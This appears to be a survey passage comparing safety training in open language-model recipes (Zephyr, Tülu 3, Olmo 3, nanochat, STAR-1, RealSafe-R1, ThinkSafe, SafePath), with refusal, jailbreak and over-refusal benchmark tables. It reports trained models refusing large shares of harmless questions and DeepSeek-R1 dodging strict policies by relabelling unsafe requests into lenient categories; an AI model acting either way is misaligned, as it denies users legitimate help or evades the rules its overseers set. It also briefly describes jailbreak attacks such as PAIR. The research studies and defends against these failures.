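Hugging Face released Zephyr-7B in October 2023 after removing safety behaviour that came with the training data. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and then applied DPO to answers that GPT-4 had rated.

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama2-Chat-70B, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained with human feedback. MT-Bench has 160 questions in eight areas, including writing, coding and roleplay, and GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10. None of the areas is safety, so being willing to help with a crime doesn't lower a model's score.

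Tunstall and colleagues say that their work was about helpfulness and did not consider whether the model would produce harmful output or illegal advice. They explain that suitable safety data is harder to produce by distillation and leave the subject for future work.

Hugging Face's model card for *zephyr-7b-beta* adds that the datasets already contained some "in-built alignment". The team found that removing this alignment raised the model's MT-Bench score and made it more helpful. The card warns that the model is therefore likely to produce problematic text when a user asks for it.

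The card lists an earlier version, Zephyr-7B-α, at 6.88, but doesn't report how much of the 0.46-point improvement came from this removal or from any other change. It is also unclear how much safety behaviour the team removed. The team's first model had opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. The team filtered out responses like these, and after all its filtering it kept about 200,000 of 1.47 million dialogues. Some of what the team called alignment may therefore have been pointless disclaimers rather than refusals of dangerous requests.

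Hugging Face also published the filtered datasets and the training code. Anyone who reused them would inherit the team's decision, even if they never thought about safety.

### Tülu 3

Ai2 treated safety differently in Tülu 3, a chat recipe it released in November 2024 with all its data, code and weights. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) began by listing the skills a general chat model should have, including safety, mathematics and coding. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and compared the results with Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's own chat version. Both models in each comparison started from the same base model, so the differences come from post-training.

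The recipe has three training stages, and safety data appears in two of them. The SFT stage uses 939,344 prompts, of which 110,983 (about 12%) come from three safety datasets:

- CoCoNot has 10,983 prompts that a model shouldn't simply answer, because they are unsafe, incomplete or impossible to settle, or because they treat the model as a person.
- WildJailbreak contributes 50,000 prompts, both plain requests and jailbreaks, with harmful and harmless examples of each.
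- WildGuardMix contributes another 50,000 of a similar kind, including some that people wrote.

Where the existing answers came from a weaker model, as in WildGuardMix, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write new ones. Some of Tülu 3's refusals are therefore distilled from an OpenAI model, as in the earlier experiment with o1-mini. But Ai2 had chosen both prompts that a model should refuse and prompts that it should answer, and it found that contrasting examples such as those in CoCoNot helped prevent over-refusal.

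Safety prompts also make up about 15% of the pool for the second stage, preference tuning with DPO. The third stage is reinforcement learning on mathematics and precise instruction-following, where a program checks the answers. The reward, like the one for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, does not measure safety.

The team measured safety with six benchmarks throughout development. Four test whether a model refuses harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks. The other two, XSTest and WildJailbreakTest, also test whether a model answers harmless requests that look suspicious. The table gives the percentage of prompts handled correctly. It includes Hermes 3, a chat model that Nous Research trained from the same Llama 3.1 base.

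| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | Tülu 3 8B, final | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Hermes 3 70B | Tülu 3 70B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 82.8 | 98.4 | 94.7 | 80.6 | 54.7 | 97.8 |
| XSTest | 92.7 | 90.4 | 93.3 | 87.1 | 89.3 | 92.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 86.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 81.3 | 66.6 | 98.9 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 78.8 | 95.8 | 85.5 | 71.0 | 56.3 | 86.7 |
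| Do-Anything-Now | 45.0 | 88.3 | 62.0 | 80.0 | 26.7 | 67.7 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 65.6 | 86.7 | 78.8 | 59.2 | 53.8 | 86.2 |
| Average | 75.2 | 93.1 | 85.5 | 76.5 | 57.9 | 88.3 |

Tülu 3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct on safety by 10 points at 8B and 12 points at 70B. It also scored slightly higher on XSTest, which penalizes refusing harmless requests, so its higher safety score didn't come from refusing everything. Its one loss was on Do-Anything-Now, where the 70B model scored 12 points lower than Meta's. That benchmark wraps HarmBench requests in a well-known family of jailbreak templates.

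At 405B, the largest size, the advantage disappeared. Tülu 3 averaged 86.7 and Meta's model averaged 86.8. In the same comparison, DeepSeek-V3 scored 72.2 and GPT-4o, a leading closed model at the time, scored 90.9, about four points higher than Tülu 3, whose recipe is fully open.

These scores probably overstate Tülu 3's safety. Ai2 held back a second set of benchmarks until the end to check that it hadn't just tuned the model to the first set, but the second set covers every skill except safety. Ai2 researchers also helped create the training data, two of the six tests and WildGuard, the classifier that judged the answers. Lambert and colleagues removed training prompts that overlapped with the tests (about 1% of each of the two larger safety sets). That prevents direct copying, but the model still trained on prompts in the same style, an advantage Meta didn't have.

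### Taking the safety data out

Lambert and colleagues also repeated the 8B SFT stage without the three safety datasets. The average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Scores for other skills hardly changed: MATH went from 31.5 to 32.6, GSM8K from 76.2 to 76.9, and HumanEval, a programming test, from 86.2 to 84.5. The team concluded that its safety data was "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning it affected safety and little else.

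They report one run of each kind. When they repeated the full SFT stage with five random seeds, the average over all benchmarks varied by only 0.3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain an 18-point fall. The small changes in the other scores could easily be noise.

Hugging Face found that removing alignment made Zephyr more helpful, but Ai2's model scored 12.4 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, both with and without the safety data. One possible reason for the difference is that Zephyr's data contained disclaimers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had added to its answers to harmless questions, while Ai2 selected its safety examples and included harmless ones for contrast.

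The safety tax was also much smaller for Tülu 3 than for the reasoning models that Li and colleagues retrained on SafeChain. This may be because Ai2 added its safety examples while first teaching a base model to chat, rather than retraining a finished reasoning model. But Tülu 3 doesn't write long reasoning traces, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Even without the safety datasets, the model scored about as well on safety as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The remaining data included 100,000 real conversations with GPT-4, which may have contained refusals. Those conversations are unlikely to fully explain the result, because the safety score rose from 93.1 to 95.2 when the team left them out and kept the safety data. A permissive model also gets credit on XSTest for answering the harmless questions, which raises its score.

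Later training weakened the safety that SFT had added. The 8B model's average safety score fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after preference tuning and 85.5 after reinforcement learning. The 70B model's fell from 94.4 to 89.0 and then 88.3. Most of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks. On Do-Anything-Now, the 8B model dropped from 88.3 to 62.0. Preference tuning lowered the averages more than reinforcement learning did, which is surprising because only preference tuning included safety prompts. Including safety data in a stage evidently doesn't guarantee that the stage preserves safety.

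### Olmo 3

Ai2 applied this approach to reasoning models in Olmo 3, which it released in late 2025. Ettinger and colleagues kept the six safety benchmarks that Ai2 had already used for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. For the final evaluation, they added four that were common in other developers' recent safety reports.

Safety examples make up a much smaller share of the SFT data than in Tülu 3, mainly because Ai2 added so much other data. The number of safety examples fell by only about a fifth.

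When testing Tülu 3, the team always took the model's most likely next token. The Olmo 3 reasoning models quickly broke down with little or no randomness, so the team sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, which allows less likely tokens. The Olmo 3 scores are therefore not strictly comparable with those for Tülu 3, although most of the prompts are the same.

The best outside evidence on the result is Latif and colleagues' SORRY-Bench comparison, in which the main reasoning model was far safer than the version trained only on mathematics. The two models differ in more than their safety data, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of that data alone. But the comparison shows that a fully open recipe can produce a model that reasons well and usually refuses harmful requests.

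### nanochat

Some open recipes are meant mainly for teaching. A popular example is Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a small codebase for building a chat model from scratch, with the slogan "The best ChatGPT that $100 can buy". When it appeared in October 2025, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) counted about 8,000 lines of code in *nanochat* and estimated that training would take four hours on rented processors. According to a 2026 version of its documentation, matching GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, costs about $48.

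The README, the project's main guide, describes *nanochat* as covering "all major LLM stages" and lists tokenization (splitting text into tokens), pretraining, fine-tuning, evaluation, running the model and a chat interface. It doesn't mention safety, and the evaluation tasks in its file listing cover science, general knowledge, mathematics, programming and spelling. The project's leaderboard ranks contributors by how quickly they train a model that outperforms GPT-2.

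In August 2026 Julian Minder published *pretraining-priors-d26-sft*, a model with 973 million parameters that he fine-tuned on *nanochat*'s default mixture of 789,759 conversations. More than half are everyday chats from the SmolTalk dataset, and the rest are multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. Minder writes in the model card that the model has "NO safety training" and will comply with harmful requests as well as it can.

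Minder's warning is an inference from the training data, as the card reports no refusal test. The model solves only 0.76% of GSM8K problems, and Karpathy compares talking to one of these small models to talking to a kindergartener. Such a model could give very little help to someone planning serious harm, so leaving out safety training is defensible.

The stronger concern is that someone who learns to build a chat model from *nanochat* will learn a pipeline without a safety stage, and may later use it with a much stronger base model. Adding safety data would take little work, because the code can already load any file of conversations.

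### What separates the two groups

Three differences could explain why Ai2 included safety training and the others didn't: an institution accountable for the model, safety tests chosen before training, and publicly available safety data. Ai2's WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix datasets date from 2024. The table compares the main cases.

| Project | Who made it | Safety in the training data | Safety tests during development | Ai2's safety data already public? |
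|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | Stanford University | None designed | None reported | No |
| Zephyr (2023) | Hugging Face | Built-in alignment removed | None reported | No |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Ai2 | About 12% of SFT prompts | Six benchmarks | Yes |
| Olmo 3 reasoning model (2025) | Ai2 | Just under 4% of SFT examples | Six benchmarks, plus four at the end | Yes |
| nanochat (2025) | Andrej Karpathy | None listed in the default mixture | None listed in the README | Yes |

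An institution's backing does not ensure that a model gets safety training. Stanford has a reputation to protect, but it responded to Alpaca's faults with filters and then by closing the demo. Apple released its open models with even less protection. *OpenELM* (2024) states that they come "without any safety guarantees" and leaves testing and filtering to users and developers.

Nvidia's Nemotron is another example. Nvidia made it by training Llama 3.1 70B Instruct further, and in Ai2's tests the safety average fell from 76.5 to 69.0. Most of that drop came from the Do-Anything-Now test, where the score fell from 80.0 to 36.3. It might still take an institution to include safety training, but the only evidence for that here is that Karpathy, the one individual among these cases, left it out.

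The choice of tests fits the cases better. Both projects that tested safety during development also included safety data, and the other three did neither. OpenThoughts ran safety tests but still published models with weakened refusal, so testing alone doesn't guarantee a safer model.

Ai2's scoring also gave its developers a reason to include safety data, because safety was one of the twelve scores in Tülu 3's overall average. In the SFT experiments, leaving out the safety data lowered that average from 60.1 to 58.0, while leaving out the mathematics data lowered it to 58.2. A developer trying only to raise the average would have kept both. Zephyr's developers had the opposite incentive, because removing safety content from the training data raised the model's MT-Bench score.

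But this explanation is partly circular, because a team that already cares about safety will probably choose safety tests and collect safety data. The tests may reflect the team's priorities rather than cause them.

The evidence of a direct effect is strongest for public data, because Ai2's earlier work allows a comparison within one institution. Lambert and colleagues trained a Llama 8B base model on the data for Tülu 2, the previous version of the recipe, and it scored 70.7 on safety. Training on the Tülu 3 data raised the score to 93.1, but only to 74.7 without the three safety datasets, so those datasets account for most of the improvement. They also make safety training easier for the next group, which can download examples that Ai2 had to build or collect.

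However, groups haven't always used the data when it was available. Open-R1, OpenThoughts and *nanochat* all came after these datasets and left them out. A shortage of data wasn't the only obstacle in 2023 either, since Hugging Face removed some of the alignment it already had.

The projects also had different purposes, which may explain the difference as much as any of these three factors. Ai2 wanted a general chat model comparable to Meta's. Karpathy wanted a short program that people could read, and Tunstall and colleagues wanted to show that distillation could make a small model helpful. Each project mostly measured what it set out to achieve. Differences in personnel don't fully explain the results, because Nathan Lambert was a main author on *Zephyr* and, a year later, first author on *Tülu 3*.

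There are too few cases to separate these explanations. Both of the detailed successes come from Ai2, with shared tests and related data, so they count for little more than one independent case. Ai2 also had all three supposed advantages. Microsoft included alignment data in Phi-4-reasoning too, so Ai2 isn't unique, but that example doesn't show which advantage mattered. Nobody has run all these models through the same refusal tests, so they can't be ranked by safety. The experiment without safety data is much stronger evidence, but it shows only that the data made Tülu 3 safer with almost no loss in its other skills. It doesn't explain why Ai2 chose to include the data when others didn't.

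## Attempts to rebuild the safety methods themselves

Tülu 3 learned to refuse mainly from examples of refusals. Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment are more elaborate methods that teach a model to apply written rules, and outside groups have tried to rebuild both. Anthropic published the principles it used. OpenAI explained the steps of its method but kept the training data private, so groups copying it had to write their own policies and examples.

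### How Constitutional AI works

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in December 2022. The constitution is a list of principles in plain language, such as choosing the less harmful of two answers. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup et al., 2026) describes two stages: supervised fine-tuning on answers revised to fit the constitution, then reinforcement learning in which the constitution replaces human preference labels.

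The first stage turns bad answers into training examples:

1. A chat model with no harmlessness training answers a harmful request, usually by complying.
2. The developer shows the model its own answer together with one principle and asks for a critique.
3. The model rewrites the answer to fix the faults it found. The developer can repeat the critique and revision with other principles.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the requests and the final revisions, leaving out the critiques.

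In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request. Another model estimates the probability that each answer better fits a given principle. If it gives the first answer a probability of 0.8, that number becomes the label for the pair. Anthropic trained the reward model on these labels instead of human rankings, but still used human labels for helpfulness.

Beltoft and colleagues point out that people can read, cite and dispute a constitution, whereas ordinary preference data leaves the developer's values unstated. They also note that AI feedback can only be as good as the model that gives it, a limit that matters for small open models.

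### Open versions of Constitutional AI

Hugging Face published an open version, *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*, in February 2024. The team had Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open-weight chat model, answer harmful prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and then critique and revise its own answers. They then trained the model with DPO instead of reinforcement learning, using each revision as the preferred answer and the first attempt as the rejected one. This takes less compute, but it leaves out the AI feedback, because the team treated every revision as an improvement instead of having a model compare two new answers against a principle.

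*Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) tried the method on Llama 3 8B. The success rate of attacks fell by 40.8%, but the model's helpfulness score also fell by 9.8%. The final model showed signs of model collapse, a decline in quality that can occur when a model trains on its own output. An 8B model may not write revisions good enough to learn from.

Thomson Reuters, the news and information company, worked at a much larger scale. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model that its developer had already post-trained, and tried to align its values with a document called the Public AI Constitution. They first edited the weights directly. They computed the difference between the model's average hidden states on sensitive and neutral prompts, and removed that direction from the edited layers' outputs.

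They then ran DPO on preference pairs much like Hugging Face's. Subject experts corrected some of the model's answers to fit the constitution, and three open models, given the constitution, rewrote others. A judge model filtered out refusals and rewrites that were outdated or evasive.

The project's main test, scored from 0 to 100, covered disputed geopolitical topics. The realigned models gained about 75 points on it, while their general capability changed by no more than a point. With reasoning switched off, refusal of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 points.

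The realigned large model, Snowdon, did worse on a separate adversarial test, scoring 78.8 compared with 95.9 for the original Qwen model. After several more training stages, the finished Thomson model recovered to 93.4. Chen and colleagues don't explain the drop. One possible cause is the judge's filter, since the machine-written pairs never presented a refusal as the better answer. Using a constitution to change a model's political answers can also weaken its resistance to misuse.

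### How deliberative alignment works

Constitutional AI uses the principles to make training data, and the finished model need never mention them. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, trains a reasoning model to recall the relevant policy and reason about it before answering:

1. OpenAI gives a reasoning model without safety training a prompt and the text of the policy that covers it.
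2. The model reasons about how the policy applies and then answers.
3. A judge model that can read the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on what remains. The model now has to supply the rules from memory.
5. In a round of reinforcement learning, a reward model that can read the policy scores new answers. It doesn't see the reasoning trace, because rewarding the trace could train the model to write reasoning that only looks good.

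In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work on the method for giving no concrete policies or datasets for others to use, and OpenAI's combination of SFT and reinforcement learning for being expensive. Their version keeps the first four steps and drops the fifth.

### STAR-1

STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 training examples. Wang and colleagues collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 public sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. They sorted these into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm, and wrote a policy for each one based on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They then gave DeepSeek-R1 each request with its policy and had it generate a reasoning trace and an answer.

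GPT-4o scored every result from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the right policy, and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three. The team cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly removing examples from the sources and categories that had the most. Fine-tuning an 8B model on the result took 45 minutes on eight GPUs.

The table shows results for DeepSeek's distilled models. Safety is the share of responses that Llama Guard judged safe, averaged over four sets of harmful prompts, and reasoning is the average accuracy on five benchmarks.

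| Distilled model | Safe responses, before → after | Reasoning, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% → 90.3% | 44.2 → 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% → 93.3% | 60.4 → 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% → 94.6% | 56.3 → 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% → 95.6% | 70.2 → 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% → 96.1% | 74.8 → 76.1 |

On average, safety rose by 40 points and reasoning fell by 1.1. All five models were also safer than the ordinary Qwen and Llama chat models of the same size. This result is striking for so little data, especially because the teacher, R1, is rather poor at refusing harmful requests when it isn't given a policy.

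Including reasoning traces in the training examples made the reasoning models safer. When the team deleted the traces and trained on the answers alone, the 7B model's rate of safe responses fell from 93.3% to 79.2%, and the 1.5B model's fell to 54.1%. Ordinary chat models did better without the traces. Qwen 7B Instruct gave safe responses 97.5% of the time without them and 93.8% with them, so the best safety data for a reasoning model isn't necessarily the best for a chat model.

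The training also caused over-refusal. Two of the models answered only 68.9% of XSTest's harmless questions on average. Training on up to 915 additional harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones raised that average to 78.1% but lowered the safety average from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### RealSafe-R1

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, also tried giving DeepSeek-R1 written safety policies, but R1 sometimes avoided the stricter rules in its reasoning by assigning an unsafe request to a more lenient category. They instead gave R1 a simpler instruction to look for obvious risks while thinking and to refuse clearly if it found any.

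The researchers used only prompts that a model should clearly refuse and kept only refusals from the responses. That left 10,000 traces for direct requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks. They fine-tuned DeepSeek's distilled models on these traces in a single pass.

The average score on StrongREJECT's plain requests fell to 0.00 at every model size, from starting scores between 0.25 and 0.62. The next table shows the score under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewording the request, and the share of XSTest's harmless questions that each model refused outright. The last column shows the average score on the paper's four mathematics, science and coding benchmarks.

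| Distilled model | StrongREJECT score under PAIR | Harmless questions refused | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.48 → 0.02 | 18.0% → 72.0% | 40.8 → 38.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.61 → 0.11 | 8.4% → 88.8% | 59.5 → 58.5 |
| Llama 8B | 0.71 → 0.25 | 6.8% → 35.6% | 55.4 → 54.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.72 → 0.15 | 4.8% → 23.6% | 68.0 → 69.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.73 → 0.27 | 4.8% → 18.8% | 71.0 → 69.9 |

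The paper calls the increase in refusals of harmless prompts "slight", but it was 80 points for the 7B model. That model's perfect score on StrongREJECT is therefore weak evidence that it can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The increase is probably due to the training set, in which all 15,000 examples end in a refusal.

The claim that the models kept their reasoning ability is better supported. The paper's averages rose at four of the five model sizes, but they include TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness on which all five models improved. Without it, the average fell by one or two points at four sizes and rose by about one at 14B.

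### The safety tax on s1.1

The safety training in STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 reduced reasoning ability only slightly, but an earlier experiment had found a much larger loss. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B separately on two sets of 1,000 safety examples. The model belongs to the *s1* line of replications, which started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. One set was a sample of SafeChain, which includes reasoning traces. The other, DirectRefusal, paired each harmful question with a short fixed trace and an immediate refusal.

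They measured the harmful-compliance rate on 1,000 questions from BeaverTails, another collection of harmful prompts.

| Model | Harmful-compliance rate | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.7% | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 |
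| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 |

The first two rows show another before-and-after test of a replication. Reasoning training on harmless data raised compliance with harmful requests by almost 44 points, one of the worst results so far.

DirectRefusal removed nearly all of the harmful compliance but lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, to below that of the chat model it was trained from. SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points and left harmful compliance at nearly twice the chat model's rate.

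Huang and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. They used a learning rate five times higher than STAR-1's and ten times higher than RealSafe-R1's. A higher learning rate makes each update to the weights larger, which overwrites more of what a model has already learned. When Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek's distilled 7B model on 1,000 SafeChain examples at their lower rate, its reasoning average barely changed, from 60.4 to 60.6. The models also differ, so the learning rate may not explain the whole difference in results.

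The loss in reasoning accuracy from SafeChain also depended on the model. It lowered GPQA by 1 point in DeepSeek's distilled 32B model and by 8 points in LIMO, another reasoning replication, whose harmful compliance rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. DirectRefusal lowered GPQA by about 15 points in both models.

### Why SafeChain's results vary so much

SafeChain became the standard baseline dataset, but other groups have got very different results from it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, training on 40,000 SafeChain examples raised the distilled 7B model's average safety score from 45.4% to 70.6%. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) reports no improvement on either of its safety tests after training the same model on SafeChain.

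SafeChain training made a newer model, Qwen3-8B, less safe. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model gave harmful answers to 4.5% of StrongREJECT's requests before the training and 39.0% afterwards. Jia and colleagues, using different tests, also found that SafeChain made the model less safe.

A likely explanation is how its makers chose the examples. They had a larger DeepSeek reasoning model answer each prompt five times and kept the prompt only if a classifier marked all five answers safe. This selects prompts that the larger model already handles well. A prompt that it answers safely half the time has about a 3% chance of being kept (0.5⁵), so the set contains few of the requests that a weak model most needs to train on.

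Lee and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen3-8B's own answers. Their safety average combines harmful answers on three tests with refusals of harmless questions, so lower is better. The average did not improve, going from 19.6% to 21.3%. This result doesn't fully explain why SafeChain made Qwen3 so much worse. Qwen3 already refused most plain requests, and the new answers may have come from a teacher model less cautious than Qwen3.

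### Letting the model write its own refusals

ThinkSafe, which Lee and colleagues released in January 2026, tries to avoid the safety tax by not using an outside teacher. They freeze a copy of the model and add a sentence to each harmful prompt saying that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse. The copy then writes a reasoning trace and an answer. It also answers harmless prompts as usual. The team uses Llama Guard 3 to remove unsafe responses, then trains the original model on the rest, with the added sentence removed from the prompts.

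The argument for this uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let p be the model's usual distribution of answers to a prompt, α the share of those answers that pass the safety filter, and p⁺ the distribution of the ones that pass. If training uses safe answers from some source r, then

KL(r‖p) = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺).

The first term is the minimum divergence needed to make the model safe, about 2.3 if only a tenth of the answers pass. The second is the extra divergence from training on answers the model wouldn't have written itself, and it falls to zero when r is the model's own safe output. Adding the instruction to refuse yields more usable answers but changes their distribution, so the second term is exactly zero only for harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee better scores.

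| Model | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Harmless questions refused | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.4% → 40.4% | 5.2% → 6.4% | 45.0 → 44.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% → 9.6% | 0.8% → 2.8% | 74.5 → 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% → 9.1% | 0.4% → 1.2% | 76.1 → 78.4 |
| R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 57.0% → 40.2% | 1.2% → 0.4% | 69.2 → 69.6 |
| R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 52.3% → 27.1% | 0.4% → 1.6% | 67.7 → 67.6 |

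Reasoning held steady or improved, except for a one-point loss in the smallest model, and over-refusal hardly changed. These results are the best evidence so far against the claim that the safety tax is unavoidable.

ThinkSafe worked much better on the larger Qwen3 models than on DeepSeek's distilled ones, which still complied with many harmful requests. Lee and colleagues say that ThinkSafe depends on the model retaining some knowledge from earlier safety training. Most of the distilled models started from base models, so they had less of this knowledge. SafeReAct, the earlier repair method, did better on two of the same models, though on different tests.

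Two features of the experiment favour ThinkSafe. Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training data and judged the harmful answers, so the model trained on exactly what the judge accepts. Lee and colleagues also trained every rival method with LoRA, which adjusts a small add-on rather than all the weights. This made STAR-1 much less effective. With full training, Wang and colleagues had reduced the distilled 7B model's unsafe answers on StrongREJECT from about 64% to 1%, while Lee and colleagues, using LoRA, reduced them only to 48%. The comparison shows that ThinkSafe works well with LoRA, but it is weaker evidence about which method is best overall.

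### Adding reinforcement learning

Jia and colleagues kept STAR-1's prompts but used reinforcement learning instead of training on its written answers. The model writes its own responses, and a general reward model, trained on preferences between chatbot answers, scores them. The training also includes a KL penalty.

They measured safety on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, and AIR-Bench. Both scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores safer.

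| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| + SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| + reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| + SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
| + reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 |

Reinforcement learning produced the safest version of each model and did about as well as SFT on reasoning. The reasoning differences are small, since one GPQA question is worth half a point, and they don't consistently favor either method. The gain on AIR-Bench is clearer, but that score counts refusals, and the main results include no test of whether the models also refuse harmless requests, so some of the improvement could be over-refusal.

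The paper has stronger evidence against relying on copied answers. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of the distilled Qwen model by 0.39 but that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Granite started higher, but the Qwen model overtook it after training. Jia and colleagues suggest that STAR-1's traces suit models descended from R1 because R1 generated them. If so, the answers in a safety dataset may need rewriting for each new model family, though anyone can reuse the prompts.

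Jia and colleagues' reinforcement learning also differs from the OpenAI step that Wang and colleagues dropped. OpenAI's reward model is given the relevant policy but not the trace. Jia and colleagues' reward covers both the trace and the answer, and their reward model isn't given a policy. None of these projects has rebuilt deliberative alignment from start to finish.

### Harm the model has to infer

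Nearly all the tests above state the harmful request openly, so a model could pass them by learning what a forbidden request looks like, without learning to judge what an answer would be used for. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, separated the two abilities by presenting each of 100 harmful requests in two ways. One version included the request word for word, while the other never stated it in a single passage, so the model had to infer the aim from the material as a whole.

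In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) present a much lighter method than STAR-1. They train a model to begin its reasoning with "Let's think about safety first" when it gets a harmful prompt. They train only that opening, and the model generates the rest of its reasoning freely. The method is their own, not a copy of OpenAI's, and took 20 training steps for the distilled 8B model. Harmful answers fell from 37.3% to 0.0% on StrongREJECT and from 36.2% to 7.7% on BeaverTails. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.4 to 84.0, while GPQA rose from 44.4 to 48.0.

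Fu and colleagues used the distilled 7B model. Only answers with the judge's top mark for fulfilling the harmful aim count as unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe, aim stated | Unsafe, aim inferred | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 28% | 66% | 1.6% |
| With SafePath | 0% | 18% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 0% | 45% | 36.4% |

Both methods scored perfectly on explicit requests, but both were often unsafe when the aim had to be inferred, one more than twice as often as the other. A benchmark of only explicit requests would not have shown this difference.

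The safety training carried over to some extent. The models' results on requests whose aim had to be inferred improved from about 66%, which suggests they learned more than to spot forbidden wording. But they also refused more than a third of harmless questions, up from almost none, so some of the improvement probably comes from refusing more requests of every kind.

SafePath's better result here is surprising, because STAR-1's examples spell out which policy applies and why, which looks much more like teaching judgment than a fixed opening sentence does. But the harm in those examples is visible in the request, and the trace soon matches it to a category. A model can imitate that pattern without learning to infer what a set of innocent-looking facts could lead to. SafePath's opening sentence may prompt the model to make that inference because it doesn't supply an answer. This is a guess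 from two models of one size, and SafePath also refused slightly more harmless questions.

This weakness isn't limited to rebuilt methods. Across 15 leading open and closed models, nearly all responses were safe when the harmful aim was stated, but only 52% to 60% were safe on average when the model had to infer it, even from short texts. GPT-5.2 responded safely 76% to 92% of the time, depending on the kind of inference, and Gemini 3 Pro 28% to 48%. The models usually understood the material. When Fu and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B harmless aims to infer in the same way, it identified nearly all of them.

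OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, so it is also the closest thing to a downloadable original. Its responses were safe 86% to 91% of the time with short texts, but only 40% to 53% of the time with the longest ones. With medium-length texts, the share of safe responses rose from 7% when the model reasoned briefly to 76% when it reasoned at length, mostly because it recognised the harmful aim more often. This is some evidence that OpenAI's method produced a model that can use its reasoning to judge harm. However, the model is nearly three times the size of the STAR-1 model, and OpenAI hasn't released a version from before safety training to compare it with.

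Direct comparisons with the closed originals are even rarer. The main results for STAR-1, RealSafe-R1, SafePath, ThinkSafe and *Beyond SFT* compare open models with one another, and none includes OpenAI's o1. Chen and colleagues tested Thomson against closed models on most subjects but left those models out of the adversarial test, because hidden safeguards around a hosted model would have made the comparison unfair.

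## Evidence on honesty: false answers, lying under pressure and misleading reasoning

Most attempts to rebuild safety training teach a model when to refuse, but a model that refuses every harmful request can still make things up. DeepSeek's recipe had no honesty stage for outsiders to copy. Soon after R1's release, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On DeepSeek’s r1* that the model's last training stage left out honesty, the usual third goal for AI assistants alongside helpfulness and harmlessness.

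DeepSeek later described the two reward models in more detail in *DeepSeek-R1*. It trained the harmlessness model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. Neither set of labels records whether an answer is true, although V3 may have ranked answers lower when it detected errors. An outside group could therefore follow the whole recipe without training for honesty.

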